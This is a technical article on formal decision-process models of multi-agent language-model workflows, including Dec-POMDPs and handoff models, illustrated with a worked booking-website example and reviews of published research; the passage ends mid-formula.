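# Formal models of multi-agent LLM workflows and the analysis of their failures

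## Multi-agent workflows and the decision processes that describe them

A multi-agent workflow is a set of software agents, each built on a large language model (LLM), that work on one task under rules for who acts when, what each agent sees and how the task ends. In software development, a common use, one agent plans the work, another writes the code and another tests it. A formal model of such a workflow describes mathematically the situations that can arise, the choices open to each agent, the information each agent has when it chooses and the value of the result. Many of the models that researchers now apply to LLM workflows extend the Markov decision process, which comes from operations research and control theory and is decades older than language models.

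### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a small company runs a booking website and uses three agents to change its code. The planner turns an employee's request into a written task description, the coder writes the program, and the tester checks it. *Learning to Hand Off* (2026) starts from the same chain. Each agent's role fixes what it may see, what it may do and what goal it is given. All three can read and write files in a shared repository, which keeps earlier versions of every file, but only the planner receives the employee's request.

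An employee writes, "Add a page that lists a customer's bookings for today. Today means the date where the customer is." The planner saves a task description as a file in the repository. The description gives the page's name, the data to show and a few conditions the finished page must meet, but leaves out the sentence about the customer's location. The planner then passes control to the coder with a short message that names the file. This transfer, including the message, is called a handoff.

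The coder opens the task description and the existing booking program through tool calls, which are pieces of structured text that the surrounding software carries out as commands and answers. It writes the page and takes the date from the company's server, whose clock runs on Greenwich time. It then runs a linter, a program that looks for mechanical mistakes in code, and corrects the misspelt variable that the linter reports. The next handoff goes to the tester, which writes four tests from the conditions in the task description and runs them. One fails because the page crashes for a customer with no bookings. The tester sends the error back, the coder repairs the page, all four tests pass, and the tester issues the command that ends the run. When a customer in Auckland opens the page at nine o'clock on Tuesday morning, it shows Monday's bookings because it is still Monday in Greenwich.

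The trace of the run is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. It contains a lint error, a failed test, two repairs and four passes, but no tool reports a problem with dates. To find the omission, a reader has to compare the employee's request with the planner's file.

Some workflows have tighter rules. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) limits its planner, writer, reviewer, coder and tester to a short list of actions, such as "plan", "lint", "unit-test" and "repair", and allows a repair only after a failed lint or test. The agents share the task brief, accepted work and a compact record of changes, but each keeps a private scratchpad so that its guesses do not spread to the others. A run ends when an agent successfully issues "finalize", when the team hands the work to a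 human, or when time runs out. The booking run would also have counted as finished under these rules.

### The agent and its environment

A language model only turns text into more text, and it becomes an agent through a scaffold, the software that writes its prompts, manages its memory and passes on its tool calls. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the scaffold formats a prompt, the model answers, and the scaffold routes any tool call in the answer, adds the result to the conversation history and prompts the model again, until a stopping condition is met. In the paper's notation, the agent's policy, or rule for choosing actions, is a function of the model's policy, which governs the choice of words, and the scaffold's policy, which governs prompts, tools, memory and the order of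 work. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, instead divides the agent into four functions: observing, remembering, deciding how to act on the environment and deciding what to tell the other agents.

These descriptions usually place the linter and the test runner outside the agent. The agent chooses the call, and what the tool does belongs to the environment, along with the repository and the server clock. Ríos-García and colleagues drew the boundary there because they were comparing models and scaffolds. If every agent has identical tools, a difference in performance must come from the model or the scaffold. Qiu and colleagues likewise treat a search query, a unit test or a linter as an effect in the environment that returns a signal and leaves a record for later audit. The boundary is still a choice, because if the coder could call the tester the way it calls the linter, a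 model of the coder alone would count the tester as part of the environment.

Ríos-García and colleagues estimated how much each part of the agent matters, using more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared only two scaffolds, which both ran a single agent and differed in how the model expresses its actions. The 1.5% is therefore weak evidence about multi-agent workflows, where the scaffold also determines which agent sees which text.

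### From one decision-maker to several

The simplest formal model, the Markov decision process (MDP), has one decision-maker who sees everything that matters. For example, a shopkeeper counts the tins on the shelf every evening and decides how many to order. The count is the state, *s*, and the order is the action, *a*. The shopkeeper doesn't know how many customers will come, so the transition function, T(*s′* | *s*, *a*), gives the probability of each possible count *s′* tomorrow evening. The reward, R(*s*, *a*), is the day's expected profit. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that once the shopkeeper knows today's count, earlier counts don't improve the forecast. A solution is a policy that assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

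A parent with a crying baby has no such count to go by. The baby may be hungry or merely tired, and crying is only evidence. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers this case. It keeps the four parts of the MDP and adds an observation, *o*, with a probability for each observation in each state. Since one cry settles little, the parent should act on the history, which is everything observed and done so far. The parent can also compress the history into a belief, a probability for each possible state, and update it by Bayes' rule after every observation:

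b′(*s′*) ∝ P(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σₛ T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) b(*s*)

To update the belief, the decision-maker predicts the new state from the old belief and the last action, weights each possible state by how likely the new observation would be in it, and rescales the results so they add up to one. A single decision-maker who knows the model's probabilities can choose as well from this belief as from the full history.

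The coder in the booking workflow is in the parent's position. Suppose half of all requests need the customer's time zone, and the planner omits that requirement from one in five of those requests but never adds it to the others. Out of 100 requests, the coder then receives 60 task descriptions that don't mention time zones, 50 because the request doesn't need one and 10 because the planner left it out. Given such a description, the coder should believe with probability 1/6 that the customer's time zone matters. If it acts on the more likely reading and uses the server's clock, 10 of the 100 requests result in a wrong page. It could also ask the planner. If a question carries a loss of *c*, a wrong page carries a loss of *L*, and the planner answers correctly after rereading the request, asking has the lower expected loss whenever *c* is less than *L*/6. Actions that only gather information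 about the state can be useful in a POMDP but not in an MDP, where the agent already knows the state.

*ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, describes a single LLM agent in these terms, with the user's input or a tool's output as the observation. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) does the same, and its agent acts on the observation history. However, no scaffold in the example computes the fraction 1/6. The model receives the history as text and produces a next action, which may or may not fit the evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues found that in 68% of the traces they annotated, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. A belief is better read as a standard for what an agent could have concluded from its history than as a description of what current agents do.

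Papers use the word "state" in different ways. Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves it for the true underlying situation and notes that some papers use it for observations or histories. LLM researchers also use it in both ways. Ríos-García and colleagues, for example, use it for the task prompt plus the conversation history. In the booking example, the state in Amato's sense includes the fact that the page must follow the customer's clock, but the coder's history doesn't include that fact.

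Suppose two friends have lost each other in a department store and their phones are dead. Each sees only the nearest aisles, and the right place to go depends on where the other will go. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) describes a version of this problem with two agents on a grid with obstacles. Each agent chooses its actions based on its local history, which is its own record of observations and actions. The agents' actions at each step form the joint action, which changes the state, and the whole team receives one reward. This is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which each agent has its own set of actions and observations.

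When agents observe different things, each agent's beliefs about the state of the world depend on the other agents' policies. The coder's estimate of 1/6 depended on how often the planner drops the requirement. If the company rewrites the planner's prompt so that the planner drops it once in 50 times, a task description that doesn't mention the requirement is a mistake in only one case out of 51, and the coder should lower its estimate even though it reads exactly the same words. The designer therefore cannot choose the best policy for the coder without fixing one for the planner.

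This makes exact solutions very hard to compute. With two possible actions, two possible observations and five steps, one agent can face 31 histories, which allows 2³¹ (about two billion) policies. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies. Amato uses counts of this kind to explain why the worst-case work needed grows polynomially with the size of an MDP, roughly exponentially for a POMDP and roughly doubly exponentially for a Dec-POMDP. The counts only partly explain the difficulty, because a single controller who received both agents' observations would have far more policies, 4³⁴¹ in this example, and yet an easier problem. It could work backwards from the last step and choose an action for each history separately, which agents with separate histories cannot do.

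### Origins in economics and control theory

The idea of a group with one goal and scattered information came from economics. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, treated the team as a particularly simple form of organisation and studied it as a first step in the scientific study of organisations generally. Team members have common interests and beliefs, but they control different decisions and act on different information. In one standard problem, each manager knows the supply of a single resource and must divide it between joint production and some other use. Radner and Marschak (1955) studied team decisions in a discussion paper that a statistics journal published in 1962. In this theory, a team decided only once, and the state of the world did not change afterward.

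Models of repeated decisions under uncertainty came from control theory. According to Seuken and Zilberstein, Åström introduced POMDPs in the 1960s, AI researchers adopted them in the 1990s, and Bernstein and colleagues proposed the Dec-POMDP in 2000 and proved its worst-case difficulty. Pynadath and Tambe then built a model of this kind directly on team theory in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011; the work first appeared in 2002). They kept team theory's common goal and separate information, and added messages and a transition function, which lets the team act repeatedly in a changing world. They also allowed noisy observations, whereas the older theory made each member's information a fixed function of the state.

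Part of Pynadath and Tambe's motive was dissatisfaction with the teamwork theories then current in AI, which required agents to reach mutual belief at important moments but left out the burden of the necessary communication. Pynadath and Tambe could quantify that burden. They also proved that when communication imposes no burden, the team's problem falls to the complexity class of a single-agent POMDP. The proof assumes that messages arrive at once and without error and that agents forget nothing. The reduction works because the agents can pass on everything they observe, but the planner in the booking workflow passed on only a summary.

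### Use with language-model agents

Researchers were applying these models to language-model agents by 2023. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (July 2023) had two agents do household tasks in a simulated home, such as putting two plates on the dinner table. It modeled the task as a Dec-POMDP with communication, in which sending a message in plain English was one kind of action, but the agents did not use this model to choose their actions. As Amato points out, the planning module listed the available plans and prompted an LLM to pick one, without considering rewards. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues described a whole software team as a Dec-POMDP, although they set out the states, actions and observations in words rather than equations. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) writes out the process in full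 and splits the state into a part that the system can access and a hidden part that belongs to the user.

Amato does not count several of the best-known systems, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev, as part of this tradition. He writes that their agents share all information and neither learn nor optimise a return, and that their designers fix the interaction by hand. If that is right, a model with one decision-maker describes such a system well enough, however many agents it has. That model would be wrong for the booking workflow, where the coder never receives the request, and for the team of Qiu and colleagues, where each role gets only a limited part of the work. Choosing a model therefore requires checking what text enters each agent's prompt.

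The output of an LLM usually varies from run to run, so the same request can leave a different trace each time. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) therefore analyses the probability distribution over the agents' traces instead of the agents' rationality, because run-time behaviour is what one can measure. A useful model of that distribution should help the booking company work out what can go wrong, what did go wrong in a particular run, and what would prevent it. With the invented figures, the company can calculate before any run that 10 requests in 100 end with the wrong date. When the Auckland customer complains, the company has a trace to which the planner, the coder and the tester all contributed, and someone has to decide which step to blame. To prevent the error, the company might let the tester read the employee's original request, or have the coder ask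 a question whenever a task description involves dates. Each change alters what one agent observes and requires longer prompts or extra messages, which the company can weigh against the ten wrong pages.

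## Writing a workflow as a decentralised decision process

Before the booking company can compare two designs, for example one in which the tester reads the employee's request and one in which it doesn't, someone has to write down what can be true of a task, what each agent can do and see, and what counts as success. A Dec-POMDP is a fixed list of these ingredients. In Amato's definition, with the starting probabilities listed separately, it is the tuple, or ordered list,

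⟨I, S, b₀, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

where the curly brackets mean that every agent *i* has its own set.

| Element | Meaning | In the booking workflow |
|---|---|---|
| I | the agents | planner, coder, tester |
| S | the possible states | the date the page really has to show, the contents of the repository, each agent's notes |
| b₀ | the probability of each starting state | how often employees want each kind of date |
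| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent *i* | write a file, call a tool, send a message, wait, end the run |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | how edits and commands change the repository |
| R | the team's reward for a joint action in a state | 1 for ending the run with a correct page, otherwise 0 |
| Ωᵢ | everything agent *i* might observe | prompts, messages, tool results |
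| O | the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the new state | who receives which text, and how reliable the tests are |
| H | the number of steps, called the horizon | the limit on turns |
| γ | the discount on later rewards | 1, so a late success counts in full |

The state is again the true situation. Some of it is shared, like the repository, some is private, like the coder's notes, and some is hidden from the coder and the tester, like the date the employee wants. *Dr. MAS* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, instead uses "state" to mean the text that the active agent reads. This is enough for its purpose, but it excludes any fact missing from the text. If two employees want different dates and the planner writes the same task description for both, the coder is in the same "state" both times, and whether the page is right seems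 to be a matter of chance.

The observation function O describes the scaffold as much as the outside world, because the scaffold determines which text enters which prompt. O also covers tool outputs, such as test results. The probability of each result depends on the state, so an unreliable test has a nonzero probability of returning "pass" when the page is faulty.

The context window, the most text a language model can read at once, is harder to represent. The standard model lets an agent's policy use its whole local history, an assumption that Seuken and Zilberstein call perfect recall. Suppose the planner reads the employee's request and then opens so many program files that the scaffold deletes the oldest text, including the request, to make room. The request is still part of the planner's local history, but the planner's next action can no longer depend on it. A modeller can represent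 this by limiting the policies available to the planner, or by treating the remaining text as the planner's only observation. Amato warns that a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history, although it can be good enough in simpler problems. The model should therefore include the rule for deleting text and any action that recovers deleted text, such as reopening the request.

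A decentralised decision process can represent messages without a separate element for them. Seuken and Zilberstein proved this by doubling the set of states so that the process alternates between acting and communicating. Sending a message is then an action with a negative reward, and the other agents observe exactly that message with probability 1. Each agent's set of observations becomes much larger, since an agent may receive any combination of messages from the others, but the problem stays in the same complexity class. For a scaffold that shortens messages or delivers them late, the modeller would replace the probability of 1 with the scaffold's actual observation probabilities.

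All agents in a Dec-POMDP act at the same time, so a workflow in which agents take turns needs a "wait" action for the idle ones, unless the modeller includes the choice of the next agent in the action, as *Learning to Hand Off* does.

### The booking example in numbers

A smaller version of the booking workflow, with new invented figures, can be solved by hand. The page should use UTC with probability 0.7 and the customer's local time with probability 0.3, and only the planner sees which is required. The planner can record the requirement in a field of the task description or leave the field out. The coder follows the field if there is one and otherwise picks UTC.

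The tester then runs the page on sample bookings for which the employee's department has listed the correct dates. Since the two clocks show the same date for part of the day, some samples reveal nothing, and the tester catches a wrong choice with probability 0.6. It never rejects a correct page, and the coder always fixes an error that the tester catches. The reward is 1 for a correct final page and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward equals the success rate:

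- If the planner writes the field, the coder is always right, and the success rate is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.00.
- If the planner leaves it out, the coder is right with probability 0.7, and the tester rescues 0.6 of the remaining 0.3. The success rate is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.
- Without the field and without the tester, it is 0.70.

The tester therefore adds 18 percentage points if the field is missing and nothing if it is present. The field adds 30 points without a tester but only 12 with one. A page can also pass the test and still be wrong. When the field is missing, 82 of 100 pages pass at the first attempt, and 12 of those 82 (about 15%) use the wrong clock.

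These rates assume that the planner either always writes the field or never does. But the planner could also decide after reading the request, and the coder could treat a missing field differently. With two possible requirements and two actions, the planner has four deterministic policies. The coder can find "UTC", "local time" or no field at all, which gives it eight. If the coder always obeys a written field, only its choice for a missing one remains open, and the 32 pairs of policies reduce to the eight in this table (all with the tester):

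| The planner writes the field | Coder picks UTC if it is missing | Coder picks local time if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| always | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| only when the requirement is local time | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| only when the requirement is UTC | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| never | 0.88 | 0.72 |

A planner that writes the field only for the exception, local time, does so in 30% of tasks and still gets every page right. This depends on the coder treating a missing field as UTC. If someone rewrites the coder's prompt to default to local time, success falls to 0.72, even though the planner behaves as before.

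The table can also include a penalty for writing. Suppose a correct page is worth 1 and each written field subtracts *c*, perhaps because the planner has to look the requirement up. Always writing is then worth 1 − *c*, which beats never writing if *c* is below 0.12. If both agents know the convention, writing only the exception is worth 1 − 0.3*c*, which beats never writing if *c* is below 0.4, more than three times the first limit.

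### Two published translations

In October 2026, *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* adapted the tuple to language models by adding the vocabulary of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), the length of the context window, and the maximum length of a response. An observation is a prompt, and an action is a complete response whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because each agent writes its response from its own history, the probability of a joint action is the product of the probabilities of the agents' responses. The definition limits the history to the length of the context window but gives no rule for what to drop when the history exceeds that limit, so two scaffolds could match the same tuple even if one deletes the oldest text and the other summarises it.

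The formulation splits the state into a system-accessible part and a user-hidden part, and the reward depends only on the system-accessible part and the joint action. This fits training with automatic checks, because a program can't score a page against a requirement that nobody entered into the system. It also means that whether a failure shows up in the model can depend on where the modeller puts the requirement. If the company stores the employee's request, a scoring program can compare the page with it, and the three success rates stand. But if the requirement exists only in the employee's head and the reward is 1 when all tests pass, every run in the example earns 1, because the coder fixes the errors that the tester catches and the errors that the tester misses don't fail any test. Writing the field and leaving it out would then have the same value, and the model would no longer count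 the 12 wrong pages in 100 as failures.

The October tuple lists the observations that each agent can receive, but it has no observation function or starting probabilities. The difference between 1.00 and 0.88 depends on both, since it comes from what the coder reads and how often local time is required. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the month before with three of the same researchers, includes both and uses the same two-part state. It also defines a centralised version with the same tuple, in which every agent acts on the joint history, meaning everything that all the agents have observed and done. A designer can therefore change a workflow's information structure by changing the tuple or by changing which history a policy may use.

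In its experiments, *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* uses permissions to make the agents' observations differ in a way that anyone can check, which is rare in workflows where all agents read a common chat. One task simulates a phone with contacts, messages, reminders and settings. An inspector can read the phone's data but change nothing, and an executor can change settings, send messages and submit the final answer. Before the executor can reschedule a reminder, the inspector has to look up its details and pass them on in an earlier turn. In a second task, an explorer can search and read files, and an editor can create, move and delete them. The environment lets the editor move a file only if the explorer found its path in an earlier turn. The tasks are small, with two agents and at most four turns.

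Qiu and colleagues wrote their 2025 formulation in words, and its most precise part is the list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent may take it (for "repair", a failed lint or test), and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. "Implement function" may change only the part of the code assigned to that agent, and a larger change requires a proposal that a reviewer accepts. "Finalize" has to produce a complete result with a checklist. Preconditions fit the original definition of the Dec-POMDP well. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first version 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman gave each agent a separate set of available actions for each observation. "Repair" would belong to the set that follows a failed test. The coder therefore has to observe the failure, a condition that is easy to overlook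 in a prose description. If only the tester sees the result, the coder can't tell whether it may make a repair.

Qiu and colleagues also limited each agent's prompt to the brief, the agent's own notes, the part of the work it has to handle, and a running summary of the team's decisions and obstacles. The full messages are left out. In the booking example, this design would again omit "use local time" from the agent's prompt if the planner did not record it as a decision in the summary and the brief was the planner's description instead of the employee's request.

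The team was trained with a shared reward for quality, speed, little unnecessary discussion and compliance with rules. In the reported results, it had a unit-test pass rate of 74.6% on 120 coding problems, against 68.1% for a team of two agents built with AutoGen, a framework for agent conversations, and 61.3% for a single model. On 150 writing tasks, it scored 98.7% for structure and style, against 94.2% for the AutoGen team and 90.1% for the single model. It also worked three times as fast as the single model.

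The Dec-POMDP's contribution is much less clear. The AutoGen team differed from the trained team in its number of agents, its rules and its lack of training, so the comparison can't separate these causes. Model size, calls and maximum context were held equal, but the paper does not name the underlying model. If the two coding scores are treated as independent, the 6.5-point lead over AutoGen is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not overwhelming for a set of 120 problems. The most useful evidence comes from a test on the writing tasks that replaced the shared reward with separate local ones. The score fell from 98.7% to 94.0%, and the average number of turns rose from 8.3 to 12.1. This supports one element of the tuple, the common reward, but the paper reports no similar test of the restricted actions or the separate observations. It also acknowledges that long documents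 and large codebases strain each agent's limited view, that judgements of style remain partly subjective, and that conversational teams could close some of the gap with unlimited budgets.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Finding the best joint policy is hard even when every element of the tuple has been filled in. Bernstein and colleagues studied a yes-or-no version of this problem, which asks whether any joint policy earns at least a given expected reward. They proved that this question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of questions for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in exponential time when given the right solution, and a complete question is at least as hard as every other question in the class. Some questions in NEXP have been proved to have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the planning problem has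 none either. The doubly exponential growth mentioned earlier is less certain because, as Seuken and Zilberstein note, it rests on a widely believed but unproven assumption.

The proof shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with the puzzle of whether certain types of tile can cover a huge square board so that all neighbouring tiles match and a given tile lies in one corner. Bernstein and colleagues turned this puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, which then names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, for example if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match, or if both agents got the same square and named different tiles. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same valid plan for the entire board.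 A single controller who saw both squares would only need to name two tiles that fit each other. The environment reveals each position one binary digit at a time, so a short history can pick out one square among exponentially many.

Researchers have found exact solutions for toy problems. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) describes a standard one, in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. Each agent can open either door or listen for an unreliable clue to which door hides the tiger. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) gives the best possible expected reward as 5.19 for three steps and 4.80 for four. For four steps there are already about 2 × 10¹⁴ pairs of policies. Good algorithms avoid checking every pair, but each extra step still makes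 the search much larger.

To solve longer problems, researchers gave up the guarantee of finding the best policy. According to *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012), most early approximate methods could not solve the standard test problems beyond ten steps either. One exception, which limits its memory use, quickly found near-optimal solutions for horizons several orders of magnitude longer. The complexity result concerns the worst case and guaranteed optimality, so good policies may still be easy to find for some problems.

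The problem is also much easier when no agent's actions affect another agent's part of the state or its observations, and the agents' combined observations reveal the full state. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that it is then NP-complete, though still hard. The booking workflow doesn't meet the first condition, because the tester observes the program the coder writes. The same paper proves that the problem remains NEXP-complete if the only change is to give the team a clear goal, such as "all tests pass".

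Language models add two obstacles. First, if an action is any response of up to 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, one agent has more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible actions at its first step. Second, an exact algorithm needs the probabilities in T and O as input, and the company would run out of data to estimate them long before it ran out of computing time. For example, nobody has a table of how likely each possible program is to pass each test.

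So anyone who uses these models has to make them smaller or solve an easier problem. The booking example reduces every possible task description to whether one field is present. This makes all 32 pairs of policies easy to check, but leaves out everything else that could go wrong. Evaluating one existing workflow is also far easier than searching for the best. The company can run it 100 times and count the correct pages, and if the true success rate is 0.88, the standard error of the estimate is about three percentage points. Training falls between evaluation and search, because it improves the agents' policies from sampled runs but doesn't guarantee the best joint policy.

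### The objection that the formalism is decorative

Even if nobody solves the full model, writing it down can be useful if it yields a prediction, a check or a training signal that a prose description would not. Some papers define a tuple and never use it again. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* is a clear example, as its agents chose their plans without consulting the reward that its Dec-POMDP defined.

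*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow that is harder to write as a decentralised decision process. Its agents carry out household tasks in simulated homes and keep structured records of what they believe and what they think their partner believes, such as "Alice believes Bob believes the apple is in the bedroom". The paper takes the sequence of updating and predicting from the Bayesian filter, the belief calculation used in POMDPs, but a prompted language model performs both steps and the records contain no probabilities. The agents send a message when this reasoning suggests that their beliefs or plans conflict.

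The method seems to work, cutting communication by 64–79% and improving task efficiency by 4–28% compared with the strongest baseline. But these results would be the same if the paper had called the records a notebook and never mentioned Dec-POMDPs. The theory gave the designers the good idea of keeping one's own beliefs separate from a partner's, but they made no further use of the tuple, though they could have. In the booking example, if the planner omits the field without regard to the requirement, a coder that finds no field should believe with probability 0.3 that local time is right. Asking the coder for its estimate would test whether its updates are actually Bayesian.

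The formulation by Qiu and colleagues passes part of the test. A program can check a trace for any "repair" that no failure preceded. This check comes from the preconditions, however, and an ordinary flowchart could also provide it. The shared reward is a training signal, and the writing experiment suggests that it mattered. The formulation contains no probabilities, so it makes no numerical predictions.

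The formalism has been most useful in training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies MAGRPO as the earliest work in its collection to treat LLM collaboration systematically as cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning and to provide an algorithm for it. Amato traces MAGRPO's update rule to a method from 2000, and MAGRPO shares that method's known weakness, estimates that are correct on average but vary a lot. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* uses the hidden state directly. After each training run, a labelling rule reads the simulator's internal state and records facts that the agents could not observe, and a small network learns to predict those facts from what each agent did observe. This labelling depends on the distinction between the state and the agents'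 histories. *Dr. MAS* shows that the hidden state isn't always necessary, since it trains agents with a model that has only the visible context.

The distinction between local and joint histories also implies a limit on what the coder can learn. Suppose the company trains its coder on examples from a better-informed coder that has read the employee's request. When the field is missing, the better-informed coder sometimes uses UTC and sometimes local time, but the ordinary coder has the same local history in both cases, so no amount of training can teach it to tell them apart. If the planner never writes the field, the pair can't do better than 0.88. Liu and colleagues ran into a problem of this kind when they trained agents with separate histories by comparing their work with that of a centralised policy. The approach performed poorly in most of their tasks, which they attributed partly to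 the gap in information.

The company can test the figure of 0.88 by running the workflow 25 times without the field. The model predicts three wrong pages on average and a 4% chance of none. No wrong pages in 25 runs would therefore be a reason to doubt one of the assumptions. Perhaps the coder asks the planner when it is unsure, or the sample bookings catch more than 60% of errors. The trace can help show which explanation is right.

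When the agents' policies are fixed, a probability tree is enough to calculate the three success rates. The theory of decentralised decisions becomes useful when the company starts to change the prompts. A tree for the existing workflow doesn't show that the workflow could get every page right with the planner writing the field in only 30% of tasks, or that the same planner policy would produce 28 wrong pages in 100 with a coder that defaults to local time.

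## Models for turn-taking and handoffs

In the booking workflow, the planner, coder and tester work one at a time, in that order. Suppose the planner takes 10 steps (model responses and tool calls), the coder 35 and the tester 15. A Dec-POMDP represents this run as 60 joint actions, each with one entry per agent, and 120 of the 180 entries are "wait". Control changes only three times, counting the end of the run.

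A model with simultaneous actions can also misdescribe what the software does. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Agent Environment Cycle Games* that most programs process the agents one after another. In one popular test environment, agents clean a river with beams that stop at the first dirty tile. The program fired the beams in a fixed order, so the number of tiles cleaned could depend on which agent was listed first, and the second agent acted on an outdated view of the river, which nobody noticed for years. Two coding agents that seem to save the same file at the same time can run into a similar problem, since one save comes last and may overwrite the other.

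Terry and colleagues therefore let one agent act at a time and add a next-agent function, which gives the probability of each agent acting next, given the state, the current agent and its action. In chess, this function alternates between the two players, while in the booking workflow it depends on the action, because the tester can send a faulty page back to the coder or end the run.

### The handoff model

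In May 2026, *Learning to Hand Off* introduced the interface-constrained semi-Markov decision process (IC-SMDP), a model in which choosing the next agent is part of the action. "Semi-Markov" means that the time between decisions can vary. The model is meant for chains of agents that belong to different companies or departments and pass on a file or a message without sharing their prompts and notes.

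The state has three layers. The latent state, *x*, governs the task, and no agent observes it directly. In the booking example, it includes the clock that the page has to use. The interface state, *m*, is the artifact that the agents pass along, here the task description and the program. Each agent *i* also has a private state, ℓᵢ, which the others can't see. The planner's private state includes the employee's request.

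At each step exactly one agent is active, and it observes

*o* = φᵢ(*m*, ℓᵢ)

The observation map, φᵢ, describes what the scaffold shows the agent, which can be the whole artifact or very little of it. In one of the paper's examples, four agents solve a mathematics problem in conversation, but each chooses who gets the problem next using only four yes-or-no facts: whether there is an answer, whether someone has modified it, whether someone has checked it, and whether the checker judged it correct.

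The active agent then chooses a pair, *u* = (*a*, *c′*), where *a* is a local operation, such as saving a file. The successor, *c′*, is either the agent that acts next, which can be the same agent or another one, or "stop". If every agent is a fixed language model with a fixed prompt, only the choice of successor has to be learned. The guarantee for the paper's learning algorithm, IC-Q, covers this case.

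The model treats everything between two handoffs as one long action of random duration τ. The coder's 35 steps become a single turn, and the value of the workflow at one handoff depends on its value at the next:

V(now) = E[reward during the turn + γ^τ × V(next handoff)]

Here γ is the discount per step, so a long turn reduces the value of everything after it. With γ = 0.99 and a coder that takes 5 steps half the time and 40 steps the other half, the expected discount over its turn is (0.951 + 0.669)/2 = 0.81. Using the average of 22.5 steps would give 0.80. This difference is small but grows as durations become more variable, so the model must include the whole distribution of durations.

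*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) enforces this kind of interface in an experiment. A reviewer reads the full record of an office request, including which approvals are missing and which actions are forbidden. A separate step then writes a handoff. An executor reads the handoff and the task goal, but not the policy record, and picks an action. If the handoff mentions a missing approval only as a caveat, the baseline executor does not treat it as an obstacle.

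### What the interface gap measures

*Learning to Hand Off* states two conditions under which an agent that sees only part of the artifact still sees enough of it. Both compare predictions from the agent's observation with predictions from the full artifact. Reward sufficiency means that the expected reward during the agent's turn differs by at most ε between the two. Evolution sufficiency means that the predicted distributions of the next artifact and the turn's duration differ by at most δ under a chosen distance measure. The pair (ε, δ) is the interface gap.

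For example, suppose the company drops the tester and lets the coder end the run. As before, 70% of requests need UTC and 30% need local time, and a coder that sees no instruction uses UTC. In one version of the workflow, the planner always writes which clock to use in the task description, but the coder's scaffold shortens the file and cuts that line. With the full file, the coder's reward can be predicted exactly, as 1 when the line specifies UTC and 0 when it specifies local time. With the shortened file, the best estimate is always 0.7, which is off by 0.3 for UTC requests and by 0.7 for local-time requests. ε is the larger of the two errors, 0.7.

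Now suppose the planner never writes the line and the coder reads the full file. Both predictions are 0.7, so the gap is zero, but the coder produces 30 wrong pages in 100 either way.

The gap, which the paper calls "the price of the interface constraint", measures only the loss from letting each agent see just part of the artifact. It leaves out any loss from the model's other restriction, that agents communicate only through the artifact. A gap of zero is therefore no evidence that the coder has what it needs. To detect the planner's omission, the company would have to compare predictions from what the coder reads with predictions from the employee's request, which would give 0.7 in both versions.

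The evolution condition matters when the reward comes later. If the company brings the tester back, the coder's turn earns no reward whatever the file contains, so ε is zero for that turn even if the scaffold cuts the line. The cut now affects the prediction of the next artifact. When the line specifies local time, a reader of the full file knows that the tester will receive a file with that line, but a reader of the shortened text can assign this a probability of only 0.3. The predictions differ by 0.7, so δ is at least 0.7 if the measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes.

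The paper proves that seeing less than the full artifact changes the best achievable value by at most

(ε + γ̄Lδ) / (1 − γ̄)

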